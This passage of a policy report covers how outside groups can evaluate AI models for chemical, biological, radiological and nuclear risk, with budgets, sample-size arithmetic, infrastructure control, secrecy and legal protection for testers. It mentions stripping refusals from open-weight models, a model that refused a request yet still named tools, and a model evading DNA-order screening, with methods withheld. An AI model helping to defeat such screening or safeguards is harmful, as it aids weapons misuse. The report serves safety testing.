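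Public access is enough to test the safeguards on the product that people use. SecureBio did this by running BioTIER on GPT-5.6 Sol after the model's limited release, and a university could do the same with any generally available model. Such tests are worth repeating because refusal rates can change within weeks. Developers have less control over these tests than over pre-release work because evaluators don't need permission to start.

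A university has much more freedom with an open-weight model. It can study the internals, fine-tune the model, switch tools on and off, and run as many queries as its computing budget allows. The developer never sees its questions, and the model doesn't change between tests, so another laboratory can check the results. In these respects, a university with a good open-weight model has deeper access than SecureBio describes having to either OpenAI model. For the same reason, the white-box methods that Charnock and colleagues recommend have so far proved useful mainly on open models.

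Anyone can download GLM-5.2, which outscored the experts on VCT's text-only questions, and remove its safeguards, so testing it only with its refusals intact would understate the risk. Laboratories that test open models for CBRN risk should measure ability with the refusals removed, under the same security they would use for a helpful-only version from a developer.

Results from open models do not transfer directly to closed ones because the two have different training data, tools and safeguards. A university can use an open model to find out how much refusals lower the score on a particular test, but the effect may be much larger or smaller in a closed model. The university can also use open models to establish a minimum for what attackers can already get. A developer could then compare its new closed model with that minimum, but it would have to run the comparison itself or give an outside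 evaluator a version without refusals.

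## How much computing, money and time does an evaluation take?

A written CBRN benchmark costs little to run once it exists. Most of the money for an evaluation goes to the specialists who write and grade the tasks, the engineers who run them and, in an uplift study, the participants. Agentic evaluations need much more computing than written tests, and their costs are growing. No evaluator seems to have published an itemised budget for a CBRN test, so planners must estimate the cost from assumed prices.

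The closest public figure comes from Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker that invited proposals in early 2025 for measuring what AI models can do. It expected most grants to be between $200,000 and $5 million, over six months to two years. These amounts cover whole projects, including building a test. The funder's priorities included cyberattacks and automated AI research but not CBRN, although it would consider other dangers if applicants supplied a threat model.

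### From model queries to human trials

Developers usually charge by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. Suppose a group asks a model 300 questions, ten times each, and each answer is 5,000 tokens long, including the model's reasoning. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, the resulting 15 million tokens would cost $300. They would cost $75 at $5 per million and $900 at $60 per million. The text that the model and the autograder read costs extra, but developers usually charge less for reading than for writing.

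Elicitation can cost more than the final test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government evaluators in nine countries and the EU, advises splitting a test into a few questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. A group with 300 questions could use 240 for tuning, which would leave about 60 for the final score. Trying 20 combinations of prompt and settings once on each tuning question would use 24 million tokens, or $480.

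An evaluator that runs an open-weight model itself pays for hardware by the hour. If a server with eight graphics processors (GPUs) produces 1,000 tokens a second, 15 million tokens take just over four hours, or about 33 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that costs about $100. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples from outside CBRN. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 GPU-hours for a study of speech recognition, and a team in Barcelona studied fetal ultrasound scans with one consumer-grade GPU. The largest language models need much more hardware than these studies used.

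Evaluators who host a model themselves also take on work that its developer would otherwise do. NAAIMES warns that compression or software faults can make self-hosted models perform below their real ability. It suggests comparing a few early results with published scores, since evaluators could easily mistake such a problem for a lack of knowledge.

Agentic runs use far more tokens because an agent may take hundreds of steps and reread its earlier work at each one. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. At $20 per million, 300 million tokens would cost $6,000, though the real cost would probably be lower because many of those tokens are input, which is cheaper. Comparing five models would cost five times as much.

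Engineers write the test code, fix it when it breaks, and read transcripts to see whether a model failed or merely misunderstood an instruction. Another reason to spend on engineering is that it can affect the results. In Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that a weaker model could easily outperform a leading one if it had better software around it. Free packages such as Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot save some of the work, but in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members agree that evaluators should check the quality of their results even when resources are limited. Three months of an engineer's time, at an assumed $150,000 a year, would cost $37,500, or 125 times as much as the queries in the 300-question test.

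Expert grading is expensive when the experts judge whole plans. If 100 people each submit one plan, each plan gets four to six reviews (as in Amazon's study), and each review takes two hours, grading takes 800 to 1,200 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that comes to $80,000 to $120,000. There seem to be no published figures on what CBRN evaluators pay their experts.

Evaluators can get more from those hours by balancing the number of items against the number of raters per item. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that, in simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, about 1,000 ratings could give reliable results if this balance was right. Capturing the full range of opinion generally took more than ten raters per item, while checking a model against the majority view required many items with a few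 raters each. The data concerned toxic comments and chatbot safety, so the exact numbers may not apply to experts judging weapons plans.

The same trade-off arises in an uplift study. Suppose half the variation in scores comes from differences between plans and half from differences between graders. With 500 reviews, grading 250 plans twice gives a standard error about 30% smaller than grading 100 plans five times. However, it requires 150 more participants, and having only two reviews per plan makes a grader's mistake harder to catch.

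Laboratory trials are probably the most expensive kind of study. The Active Site trial offered 153 people up to 39 four-hour sessions, or nearly 24,000 hours in total if everyone attended every session. Paying participants an assumed $20 an hour for that time would cost about $480,000, not counting staff, materials or laboratory space. A good chance of detecting a doubling of the odds would require roughly 620 people and up to 97,000 hours.

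A group that holds private questions or a model that does not refuse dangerous requests also has to pay for secure storage, which includes protected machines, access controls, and someone to maintain them. Securing 50 questions costs about as much as securing 500, so the expense is a greater burden on small groups. No CBRN evaluator seems to have published figures for these costs.

### Why repeated runs don't make up for having few tasks

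Repeating the same test soon stops narrowing the margin of error, as in the earlier 100-question example. This limit is a bigger problem for agentic tests, which often have far fewer tasks. Evaluators on small budgets may be tempted to rely on repetition because it costs much less than writing new tasks.

Suppose a model's true score is 60%, and each attempt is marked right or wrong. The variance of a single mark is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose 0.15 of this comes from differences between tasks and 0.09 from variation between runs of the same task. The 95% margin of error is then 1.96 × √((0.15 + 0.09 ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks).

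| Tasks | Runs of each task | Total runs | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 5.5 points |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 4.5 points |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 21 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 17 points |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 15 points |

With 20 agentic tasks, the margin of error stays at about 17 points no matter how many times the evaluator runs them. Running 40 tasks once gives a better estimate than running 20 tasks ten times, and takes 40 runs instead of 200. The 60 questions left after NAAIMES's split would give a margin of about 12 points with a single run.

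New tasks are expensive because experts write them. A question that takes three hours to write and review at $100 an hour costs $300, as much as all the model queries in the 300-question example. Evaluators should still repeat runs, because NAAIMES is right that repetition shows how much a model's answers vary. But a group that has 20 tasks and can afford only one improvement should usually write more tasks.

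### What small budgets do to negative findings

A group that is short of money may try only one prompt, choose a low reasoning setting, or stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens. Any of these choices can make a capable model fail. AISI has found that tests with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones. If an old model gets stuck early and a new one would have succeeded with more tokens, giving both the same cap will understate how much the new model has improved.

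A small budget also limits the number of tasks. Even if a model fails all 20 tasks in a representative sample, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could be as high as 14%, using a 95% upper confidence limit. That figure accounts for chance in which tasks were sampled and how the model answered, but not for poor prompts or a token limit that was too low.

The right budget depends on the attacker in the threat model. An evaluator that stops an agent after $5 of computing learns little about what an attacker could do with $5,000. Evaluators should therefore publish the token limit and number of attempts along with the score. NAAIMES also recommends reporting the reasoning setting, but leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

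Some ways of saving computing do little harm to the results. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. Evaluators can then use the saved tokens on the harder cases. They have to set the stopping rule beforehand, because stopping whenever they like the score will bias the result.

### How much fits into the time available

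More money doesn't always buy more time with a model before its release. An evaluator would need 20 to 30 experts working full time to complete 800 to 1,200 hours of grading in five business days. It would need five to eight if it had 20 business days, which the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Finding enough experts might be possible in biology, but even eight available experts would be hard to find in the nuclear field.

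Short access periods therefore push evaluators towards automated tests. NAAIMES points out that automating can lead them to measure whatever a machine can mark instead of the ability they care about. Its guidance covers only automated tests of models and excludes human uplift studies, expert assessment and most problems specific to agents. This focus makes sense because new evaluators are likely to start with automated tests, but the guidance includes little about CBRN groups' most expensive work.

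Evaluators can do some of the work before a model arrives. NAAIMES recommends preregistration, which here means agreeing on the experiments and even drafting the report before work on the model begins. A CBRN group could also recruit its graders and test its software on an older model.

Laboratory trials are too slow for pre-release decisions. The Active Site trial took eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis.

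### What to do first with a limited budget

In February 2026, the network's members listed what to prioritise as an open question. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) has since offered an answer, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. INESIA recommends that evaluators first establish who will make the decision their work will inform and which results would change what happens next. They should then run light tests for signs of a problem worth studying in depth, and state the work's limits when they report it.

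The first part of this advice would rule out a lot of testing. Many leading models already outscore virologists on written tests, so another high score on a similar test is unlikely to change a release decision. A developer deciding whether to strengthen its filters would learn more from testing the model's refusals. An official who wants to know whether a model helps beginners needs a study with human participants. A cheaper benchmark can't show this, even when the budget won't cover a study.

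Starting with a light test is riskier for CBRN because it may not draw out everything the model can do. A group that stops when it sees no sign of danger may therefore miss a real ability. The approach works if the first test uses few resources but is still sensitive, such as a small set of difficult questions put to a version of the model without refusals. Evaluators should also decide in advance how low a score would justify stopping.

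The NAAIMES guidance, published in July 2026, says it is still an open question what evaluators with few resources should prioritize. It refers readers to *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), which considers how regulators can get useful information about risk without imposing too much on developers. Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote that paper, summarizes it in *Science Policy Forum Paper*. The summary describes a three-step test of whether a required evaluation is worth the burden, including computing, development work and disruption to a product's launch.

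That is a different problem from INESIA's. A test that costs a developer very little can be too expensive for a university, and one that a university can easily afford can delay a developer's launch. Evaluators have to consider the burden on both sides when they propose a test, but knowing the developer's burden does little to help a small group decide how to spend its own money.

### Who controls what a test runs on

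Even a well-funded group may depend on someone else's computers and models. Adan and colleagues examine this dependence with a framework of four dimensions:

- Power covers who designs the evaluation and who controls the computing, data, funding and model access that it runs on.
- Access means the terms on which evaluators get those resources, including how long they last and whether they are renewable.
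- Adequacy concerns whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the setting it is supposed to describe.
- Independence is the ability to choose what to test, publish the results and continue the work without needing anyone's approval.

The most useful part is the first dimension's distinction between design authority (control over a test's questions and scoring) and infrastructure authority (control over what is needed to run it). An organisation can have full design authority but no infrastructure authority, and more money for writing questions would not give it any.

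Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, which they selected from more than 200 sources. The projects covered subjects such as African languages and medicine, but none was a CBRN evaluation. Two reviewed other people's work without running any models.

In four projects, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design, while Africans supplied data, translation or some of the tasks. In another five, Africans led the design but did not control the infrastructure. One of these was Uhura, a set of translated benchmarks from Masakhane, an African research community. The team tested OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' online services. OpenAI provided free credits and employed several of the co-authors.

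In the remaining three projects, African teams led the design and at least partly controlled the infrastructure. Only two of the 12 projects reached what Adan and colleagues call high independence. One was Sunbird's speech study, which had a grant from the Hewlett Foundation. The other was SAfriSenti, a study of sentiment in tweets by South African researchers, who used university computers and paid cloud services and had no outside funding. Projects in which African teams had authority only over the design reached partial independence at most.

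The second part of the study covers three joint testing exercises that the government network ran in 2024 and 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the last one, Kenya's institute created ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and set the scoring. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Canada is a wealthy country, so national income can't fully explain which institutes ran models.

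Control over scoring matters because people who know the subject can spot errors most easily. In the last exercise, automated graders disagreed with human reviewers most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had Kiswahili speakers who could see the mistakes, but it did not control the graders. A chemist whose test runs on another organisation's platform could be in a similar position if the automated grader is weak in chemistry.

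The study is small, and part of its main finding follows from its definitions. Adan and colleagues include the ability to run and repeat tests in their definition of independence, so a group without infrastructure can hardly score highly. They also treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the grant period, even though the grant eventually ends. The study's records come from public documents, which may omit some of what participants did and can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models.

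The distinction between designing a test and controlling what it runs on also applies outside Africa. When SecureBio tests a new OpenAI model before release, it writes its own tests, but OpenAI decides which version SecureBio gets and for how many days. By these definitions, SecureBio would probably have design authority without infrastructure authority. The two African projects with high independence could run their models themselves, but an evaluator of a closed model can't get the same control by raising more money, because the developer owns the model.

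### Credits, public computing and shared services

Evaluators who can't pay for everything can get computing and model access in several ways, which differ in price and in who can end the arrangement.

| Source | Cost to the evaluator | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Free query credits from a developer | Time spent on applications | The developer of the model under test |
| Credits from a cloud company | Time spent on applications, and again when the credits expire | The cloud company |
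| Queries at the normal price | The full bill | The developer, by closing the account |
| University or public computing | Often free or subsidised, but the evaluator supplies the engineers | The university or public body |
| A shared evaluation service | Mostly staff time for writing tasks and checking results | The institute that runs the service |

Developer credits are the weakest basis for independent work, because the company under test also decides whether to renew them. Adan and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes each support single projects and require researchers to reapply. None of the commercial programmes they reviewed publishes its rules on what researchers may publish. Even without explicit censorship, a group that needs more credits next year has a reason to avoid annoying the company.

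For a written benchmark, credits from the developer under test may not be worth the dependence they create. A group that can find $300 can pay for the queries itself. The developer could still close the group's account, but the group would not depend on the company for its budget. Agentic tests are harder to pay for. For those, a grant would be better than the developer's credits, as would pooled funding that keeps developers at a distance from the evaluators they support.

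Credits also take time to collect. IrokoBench, another African language benchmark, relied on five short-term sources, each with its own application. None of the 12 projects documented permanent infrastructure with its own computing, staff and multi-year mandate. A CBRN group with the same kind of funding could produce a good test of this year's models but have no money to repeat it on next year's. Repetition is a large part of the work. BioTIER puts each of its 542 prompts to 52 models ten times, which produces about 282,000 answers to grade.

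Evaluators can use public computing to test open-weight models without the developer's involvement. To run a closed model on a university machine, they would need the developer to give them the model's files. CBRN work on a shared machine may also need special permission, because other users or administrators might be able to see hazardous material. Some grants, such as those from the Lacuna Fund, which supported IrokoBench, require open data and public results. A group with dangerous test questions couldn't accept those terms.

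Unlike credits and public machines, a shared service can let a university test a version of a closed model that doesn't refuse requests. If a government institute already has such a version, the university could write the test and ask the institute to run it. The university would avoid most of the computing and some of the security costs, but it would have to trust the institute with its questions. Much like Kenya, it would also have no way to repeat the test if the institute lost interest.

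Adan and colleagues propose conditions that would give participants more control in joint exercises. Each participant would get direct access to models and computing, lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and have a written agreement lasting several years. It could also publish separately and keep using the data and tools it helped build. A government institute can't always share its access to an unreleased model, because the developer may forbid it. The institute could still agree to rerun a university's test on each new model, let the university's experts check a sample of the grades, and let the university publish results that are safe to release.

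## How can tests and results be shared without spreading dangerous knowledge?

Other researchers can check a test result only if they can see what the evaluator asked and how it marked the answers. In CBRN work, publishing this material can contaminate the training data of later models. It can also create an information hazard by giving attackers knowledge they would otherwise have to find and verify. Contamination stops mattering once evaluators retire the test, but the information can remain dangerous for decades. Even a report without technical detail can make people aware of a way to misuse AI, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls an attention hazard.

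### What evaluators can release separately

Evaluators can publish some parts of a test and withhold others. The parts differ in how much they help other researchers and how much harm they could do.

| Part | What other researchers gain | Danger if public | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | They can judge whether the test addresses a real risk | Low in outline, high if it spells out a route to an attack | Public in outline |
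| Method and settings | They can interpret the score and try to reproduce it | Mostly low, but some elicitation techniques could help attackers | Mostly public |
| Sample tasks | They can see the style and difficulty | Low if harmless or redacted | Public |
| Full tasks | They can rerun the test and find ambiguous questions | Often high, and contamination is likely | Vetted researchers |
| Answer keys | They can find marking errors | Often the highest of all | The evaluator and a few reviewers |
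| Model outputs | They can check the grading and spot refusals | High if the answers are correct | Redacted extracts for the public |
| Scores | They can compare models and follow trends | Low overall, higher when broken down by topic | Overall scores for the public |

The Frontier Model Forum's scheme for biology, which came out of discussions with its member companies, is precautionary. Evaluators share information more widely only if they are highly confident that doing so is safe. It has three levels:

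- The public gets the research question, the general field, the broad method, the main findings, the study's limitations and one example question from each benchmark, with any hazardous details removed.
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers, also get full threat models, detailed methods and the techniques used to improve a model's performance.
- Only those who need them to make decisions, such as the developer, the evaluator or a security agency, get private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model. Evaluators may share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

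The Canadian AI Safety Institute, by contrast, argues for openness by default, with only selected information withheld, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED). Evaluators should always publish the purpose, method, model version and settings, along with the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold dangerous datasets, methods of defeating safeguards, and questions that could contaminate future models. If they can't release a CBRN dataset, they should explain how they built and validated it, and perhaps provide artificial examples.

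Both proposals keep dangerous questions private, but they differ over how much of the surrounding material to publish, mainly on elicitation. The Forum says that many experts wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation techniques, but there was not enough agreement to list these as public. Low scores are hard to interpret without any information about elicitation. The Forum suggests publishing the hours spent and general principles such as tool use, which seems a reasonable minimum. The Canadian default of publishing is better for most other settings and for the statistics, since an attacker learns nothing useful from a confidence interval.

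The Forum also lets some disclosures depend on a test's results. An evaluator might withhold the name of an unreleased model, for example, if the test found a serious weakness in it. This protects the public while the developer fixes the problem. But if evaluators name models only when the findings are reassuring, the public record will make models look safer than they are. Evaluators could reduce this bias by deciding before the test what would justify withholding a name and later publishing what they withheld.

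Redacted outputs can be very informative. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio quoted a reply in which the model refused a protein-design request but named suitable tools anyway. SecureBio replaced the objective and the tool names with descriptions in square brackets. A reader can still see that the reply gave real help despite the refusal.

Scores broken down by topic need more care. Marshall and colleagues found that a single topic accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous BioTIER prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic. The researchers published these figures but called the topic only "CA-1", because naming it would have shown attackers where safeguards were weakest. Developers can learn from the paper that their safeguards probably have a gap, but they need more information to fix it.

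A finding can be dangerous even when its details are withheld. SecureBio disclosed that the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol could usually get past a commercial system for screening DNA orders, using a method that was already known. Its public summary names neither the method nor the system. Policymakers and suppliers have good reason to know that models can do this, but the same knowledge could also help an attacker, and redaction can't remove that part of the risk.

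### How SecureBio protects its tests

SecureBio has published the practices it uses to protect its evaluations. It keeps a holdout set of questions for its evaluations that it shares with no outside body, and it regularly compares models' scores on those questions with their scores on the rest to detect leaks.

Many leaks will go undetected if the holdout set is small. Suppose a benchmark has 250 shared questions and 50 held-out ones, all equally difficult, and a model that has seen none of them would get half right. The difference between its two scores then has a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a leak that added 10 points to the shared score would usually go unnoticed. With 150 questions in each set, the margin falls to about 11 points.

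ISED argues that evaluators have to withhold a large share of their questions, because a developer can use the released ones to generate similar training material. How much to withhold is still under debate. Training on similar material could also raise the score on the withheld questions, in which case comparing it with the score on the released questions would not reveal the training.

Holdout questions also don't stay entirely private when the model is closed, because SecureBio has to send them to the developer's servers unless it can run the model itself. AISI asks developers not to log test questions for this reason. SecureBio withholds the solutions and scoring information for its private tests, so a developer that kept the questions would still have to work out the answers. A company with expert staff may be able to do that, so withholding them is only a partial defence.

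SecureBio also adds canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters that mark a file as test material. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on the file. Canary strings work only if developers cooperate, and they fail if someone rewrites a question or copies it without the string. They also don't stop people from reading the questions.

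SecureBio reports overall statistics so that developers can't identify individual tasks and train for them. This also makes it harder for developers to find a faulty question or fix a specific weakness. ISED notes that developers may need detailed findings to make their models safer. Evaluators could reasonably give developers the details of safeguard failures, which they can fix, while keeping the answers to knowledge questions private. Even overall scores reveal some information about the test if a developer can retest often, because it can keep whichever changes raise the score.

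For some tests, SecureBio keeps the questions and runs the evaluation itself for developers and others. This avoids handing over a file that someone could copy. But other researchers can't rerun the test, so they have to trust that SecureBio asked good questions and marked the answers correctly.

SecureBio uses tiered access for BioTIER instead. Organisations can ask for the benchmark to evaluate models, and those with a track record in AI safety research can ask for the study's data. A university chemistry department new to evaluating models may not have that record. Vetting can also fail. Marshall and colleagues list credential sharing, false identities and the difficulty of verifying intent as problems with giving scientists special access to AI models. The same problems would affect access to a dataset, which can't be recalled once someone has copied it.

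SecureBio's contracts forbid companies from training on any part of its evaluations. SecureBio says its procedures would prevent harmful misuse even if a company broke this rule, but doesn't explain how. To act on a breach, SecureBio would first have to detect it, and outsiders can rarely inspect a developer's training data.

SecureBio also redacts material from its reports if it falls within BioTIER's refusal set, or if SecureBio judges it hazardous after consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. It states whether any redactions affect its conclusions. Developers may identify confidential business information for redaction before publication but may not remove unfavourable findings. By contrast, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

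Linking redactions to BioTIER gives SecureBio a standard it set before seeing the results. However, the standard covers only biology, and the public can't check it because the refusal set is private. Marshall and colleagues suggest that a similar tiered system might work for chemical and radiological risks, but an evaluator in those fields would first need specialists to agree on the boundaries.

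### Blind testing at NIST

A neutral body can hold test data that neither the public nor the developers have seen. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched such a programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Researchers supply an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores on a leaderboard, with measures of uncertainty. One stated purpose is to use data that would be undesirable to distribute publicly, which could include CBRN questions.

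AITE doesn't yet meet that need. It began with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tests cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and none measures weapons-related ability. NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases, at a pace that depends on its capacity and on how many people take part. It warns that scores on so few tests may not predict performance on new tasks.

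NIST says it will protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret. However, its road map lists security good enough for this category as a goal for the completed programme. Before submitting hazardous questions, a group should therefore find out which protections already exist. Classified nuclear questions would need stronger protection than this category provides.

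Blind data also stays secret only if NIST controls the computers used for testing. If NIST has to query a closed model on the developer's servers, the developer could record the questions. The public leaderboard poses a different risk for CBRN tests because it names each model, and a ranking by skill in virology could help an attacker choose one. NIST could publish such results in broad bands and give exact scores only to vetted readers, but AITE's current plan is to publish the scores of every eligible model.

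### What evaluators can tell each other

Groups that trust each other could share more with each other than they publish. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the international network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Both institutes are in countries with leading AI companies, so they may have information that other members can't get.

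NTI's international working group is much stricter. Everything that participants present must already be lawfully public, and they may discuss methods only at a high level. They may not share exact prompts, jailbreaks, weaknesses of specific models, unpublished technical details, or laboratory protocols and troubleshooting advice. They also can't get round the rule by removing names from restricted material. The Chatham House Rule lets participants use what they hear as long as they don't attribute it to a person or organisation, but it doesn't let them reveal anything they couldn't otherwise share.

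This rule makes it easier for evaluators from rival countries to meet at all. They can explain why published scores for the same model differ. But they can't show each other the questions in a private test, so the group may be unable to find out if faulty questions caused the difference, and therefore can't do the job of a trusted reviewer.

### Legal risks for evaluators

Export controls may be one reason for NTI's public-information rule. These laws restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries, but US controls generally don't cover information that is already public. Showing controlled technical information to a foreign national inside the US can also count as an export. A university group with foreign students may therefore need legal advice before sharing a detailed answer key in chemistry or nuclear engineering with all its members. SecureBio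 says it takes legal advice on these rules, but a small academic team may have to rely on a university office with no experience with AI benchmarks.

Developers' terms of use are a more common problem. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a review of seven leading developers, none of which offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. According to Stanford HAI, companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or suspend researchers who report flaws. CBRN evaluators are especially exposed because their questions can look just like an attacker's. If the most dangerous questions trigger a suspension halfway through a test, the answers collected so far can also be biased.

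Researchers have proposed a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. CyberScoop reports that the US Justice Department adopted a similar policy for computer security in 2022, when it announced that it would stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't clearly cover a researcher who asks a chatbot about weapons, because they may not be looking for a security flaw. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, a group that works on security law, said that legal protections for testing need to cover harmful outputs explicitly.

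The main development in 2026 was a voluntary scheme, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne launched on 20 January. HackerOne runs programmes that reward people for finding software flaws. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes the scheme as a shared standard for authorising and legally protecting researchers. It can help only those who test the systems of companies that adopt it, and a company's promise can't exempt anyone from export controls.

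Congress does not seem to have created a legal safe harbour for AI researchers. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed creating one through the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would exempt organisations from antitrust law when they exchange information about certain AI security risks in good faith. That could make it easier for developers and evaluators to share findings, but it wouldn't protect a researcher's account. "Safe harbour" can also mean protection for developers. The bill described in VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* would shield them from civil lawsuits if they published details of their models, including evaluation methods.

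A broad safe harbour would be risky for CBRN work, because someone seeking help with a weapon could claim to be testing the model. A narrower one could require evaluators to register with the developer in advance, name an institution that takes responsibility for them, and follow rules on storing and publishing what they find. University teams could meet these conditions, but independent researchers would find it harder. Registration would also let developers know who was testing their models, and they could use it to keep out critics unless someone else decided who qualified.

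### Does secrecy hide weak tests?

Private tests can contain wrong answers, ambiguous questions or tasks that have little to do with an attack, and the public can't find out. A developer can also cite danger as the reason for publishing little about a poor evaluation. Developers leave out a lot even when the test material is public. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM, a list of reporting criteria. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met, at least partly, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA. That test comes from a public benchmark, so the danger of its questions is a poor explanation for the gaps. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 criteria for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 met no more than 11 of 23.

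Defenders of private tests can reply that trusted reviewers could inspect them confidentially. A reviewer could visit the evaluator, draw a random sample of questions, and check the answers and grading on the evaluator's own machines. If a sample of 60 questions contained no errors, the reviewer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the questions were faulty. The reviewer could then publish that figure and an opinion on whether the tasks were relevant, without revealing any questions.

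Outside review of private questions is a good answer in principle, but evaluators have to arrange it and publish the results. BioTIER's three rounds of expert review are valuable for controlling quality, but they are not an outside inspection. SecureBio's published practices include consulting outsiders about what to redact, but do not mention asking them to check its private questions. Until evaluators publish the results of outside reviews, critics are right to give less weight to scores from private tests.

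Private review also has limits. A few reviewers will miss mistakes that hundreds of readers might have found, and in radiological and nuclear work the only qualified reviewers may have helped write the test. An evaluator could choose a friendly reviewer or use a confidentiality agreement to suppress criticism. To prevent this, another body could appoint the reviewer, and the evaluator could agree in advance to publish the verdict, whatever it is.

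How much secrecy is justified also depends on what the evaluator claims. Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum want more disclosure when a developer uses a test to argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need to check such a test closely, because a test too weak to detect the ability would give the same result. The model's failed answers are also less likely to help an attacker, although the test's questions and correct answers may still be dangerous.

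Evaluators could publish much more of their older material. Once they have retired a saturated test, contamination is no longer a reason to keep its harmless questions private. Publishing them would let other researchers find errors and judge the evaluator's standards. The dangerous questions would have to stay private, but reviewers would still need to inspect them because they may differ in quality from the harmless ones.

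## What makes an outside evaluator's findings credible?

When an evaluator keeps its test questions private, readers have to take much of what it reports on trust. They can still ask whether it is competent to run the test, whether it could report unfavorable findings about the developer without being penalized, and whether it publishes enough for others to judge the work. Several outside evaluators now disclose their conflicts of interest in some detail. Independence is harder to achieve than disclosure, mainly because a developer can refuse to let a critical evaluator test its next model.

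### Competence, independence and openness

An evaluator can be expert, independent or open about its methods without being all three. Amazon and Nemesys recruited dozens of specialists for the Threshold Exceedance study and published their criteria in detail, but Amazon owned the model being tested. A university group that pays for its own queries is independent of the developer, but it may have no chemist who can tell a useful answer from a useless one. A government laboratory may have excellent nuclear specialists and no financial tie to any AI company, yet publish nothing about its tests.

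Competence and independence can also conflict. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that evaluators need people with expertise, and that such people have probably crossed paths with people at the companies during their careers. METR says its new conflict-of-interest policy balances "required skills and potential bias". Excluding everyone who had ever advised a developer could perhaps work in biology, but it might leave a radiological panel with no members.

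An evaluator's bias toward the developer weakens a clean report more than an alarming one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability, and that a test detects the ability 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the evaluator always reports honestly, a clean report lowers the probability of danger from 50% to about 17%. If the evaluator reports half of its alarming results as clean to please the developer, a clean report lowers the probability only to about 38%. An alarming report from the same evaluator is still conclusive, because the test gives no false alarms and the evaluator has not invented any.

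SecureBio's warning about GPT-5.5 is therefore more persuasive than a favourable report would have been under the same terms, because SecureBio criticised the model even though it depended on OpenAI for access. Some evaluators may have the opposite interest. A non-profit whose donors worry about AI catastrophes might find it easier to raise money after an alarming result. Readers who suspect this have reason to trust its warnings less and its reassurances more.

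### How a developer can influence an outside test

A developer's influence over an evaluation begins when it chooses the evaluator. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will work as embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting its AI tools to other businesses, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic whatever the evaluation contract says. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment. Accenture referred NPR to the two companies' press releases, which do not address the potential conflict.

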